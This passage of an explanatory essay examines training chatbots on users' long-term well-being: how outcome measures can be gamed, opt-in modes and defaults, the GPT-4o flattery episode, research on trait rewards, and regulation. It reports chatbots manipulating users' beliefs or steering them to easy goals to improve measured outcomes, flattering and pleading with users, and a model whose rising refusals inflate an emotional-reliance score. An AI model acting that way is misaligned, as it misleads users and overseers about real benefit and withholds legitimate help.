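*D* can also be manipulated. Regret depends partly on what people believe, so a chatbot could reduce it by persuading someone that cutting off their sister was brave. The people who felt worst may have stopped using the product, so they never see the follow-up question. Progress towards goals can be manipulated too, since a chatbot can steer people towards goals that are easy to reach.

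Another objection is privacy, because a company that checks on users' relationships two weeks later is collecting sensitive information. Anderson and colleagues agree, and ask for minimal signals from volunteers. They add that engagement rewards already shape people's lives without anyone auditing the effects, which is a fair reply to the claim that doing nothing is neutral. However, volunteers differ from other users, so a model trained on their outcomes may serve other users badly.

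### Letting the user choose, and the objection from paternalism

Companies that reward long-term outcomes can be criticized for deciding what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues respond to this criticism by making their well-being mode optional. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarizing.

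They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Evidence from feeds suggests the default may matter more than anything else about the mode. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users switched off the ranked feed. An opt-in coach might reach a similarly small share of users, and probably not the ones who most need to hear an unwelcome opinion.

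Controls on feeds have the same weakness. They change the formula for one user at a time, by lowering a topic's score or filtering out an account, and on most platforms only a few percent of people use them. Some are also inconvenient. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* tells users who want unpersonalised reels to use the search box in another tab. Making a control visible on every post has raised its use as much as tenfold.

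Few people use feedback buttons, but their clicks can improve the feed for everyone. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking raised a "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts by 8% to 10%. Groups can abuse such signals by coordinating to report or hide an opponent's posts, so some platforms cap each person's influence or give users trust scores.

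Given a choice, some users will ask for what a company is trying to remove. Many remained attached to GPT-4o after the flattery episode of April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 launched that August, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that when OpenAI announced it would retire the model for good on February 13, 2026, about 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it each day, and some were trying to build copies. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated users might benefit from practising with a friendly chatbot, and that some could grieve for it as they would for a friend.

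These users knew both models and preferred the older, warmer one, which is better evidence of what they value than a count of minutes. Their preference doesn't show whether that model was good for them. But warmth can be separated from flattery, at least in principle. OpenAI's newer models let people set warmth and enthusiasm, and a company could follow that setting while still training the model to disagree when the user is wrong.

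### What the laboratories say and what they have trained

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. It argued that this need not hurt revenue, because people who get real help will stay subscribed. It also said that ChatGPT should, for instance, help someone think through whether to leave their boyfriend instead of deciding for them. OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback, and that over 90 physicians had helped write criteria for judging long conversations.

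The statement describes OpenAI's aims, but not how the company measures whether people did what they came for, or how much weight that has in training. OpenAI kept counting return visits, and two months after the statement it set its internal goal of 5% more daily users.

In later OpenAI research, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and protecting people's agency. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health and law, each with criteria for a good reply. The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for meeting the criteria. They compared this model with one given the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

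The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, with 30 significant improvements and 3 significant declines. Several of the results bear on engagement:

| Measure | Usual training | With 5% trait data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance (score out of 1) | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| Mental health support, first test (score out of 1) | 0.385 | 0.479 |
| Mental health support, second test (score out of 1) | 0.463 | 0.519 |
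| Refusals across the alignment tests | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| Refusals in everyday chats | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The most informative comparison was a model trained with the same 5% of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests checked, while the trait rewards led to significant improvements on seven. So the improvement came from the trait rewards, not just from exposure to difficult conversations.

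The perfect score on emotional reliance deserves some suspicion, because refusals on that test rose by 33 percentage points. A chatbot can avoid making people dependent by declining to talk, but then it can't comfort them either. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests among replies where neither model refused. It also scored higher on graduate-level science questions and software engineering. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues graded only replies, and didn't follow users for a month to see whether they slept better or used ChatGPT less.

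Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more explicit about engagement than OpenAI's statement. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should not flatter people, or foster excessive engagement or reliance, when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for comfort should also have other support. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, not out of compulsion. The document is equally firm against moralising and paternalism.

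Fortune (2026) describes a training method in which the model uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own answers. But Anthropic gives no measure of whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude. It also warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and the Claude Opus models' failures on the EUDAIMONIA benchmark suggest that it does.

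### Rules in force in late 2026

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the options, warnings and risk checks around the reward formula rather than the formula itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The risk requirement is the nearest thing in law to a well-being constraint, though each platform writes its own assessment before auditors and regulators see it. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Companion chatbot messages begging a user to stay another minute probably fall below that threshold.

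American states have focused on children. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A user who sends one message a minute could take 180 turns before the first reminder. Another California law, SB 976, restricts feeds based on minors' personal data unless a parent consents, and technology companies have challenged it in court.

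China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closest to regulating the objective. They forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to offer a convenient way to turn off personalised recommendations. They don't specify how a company should measure addiction.
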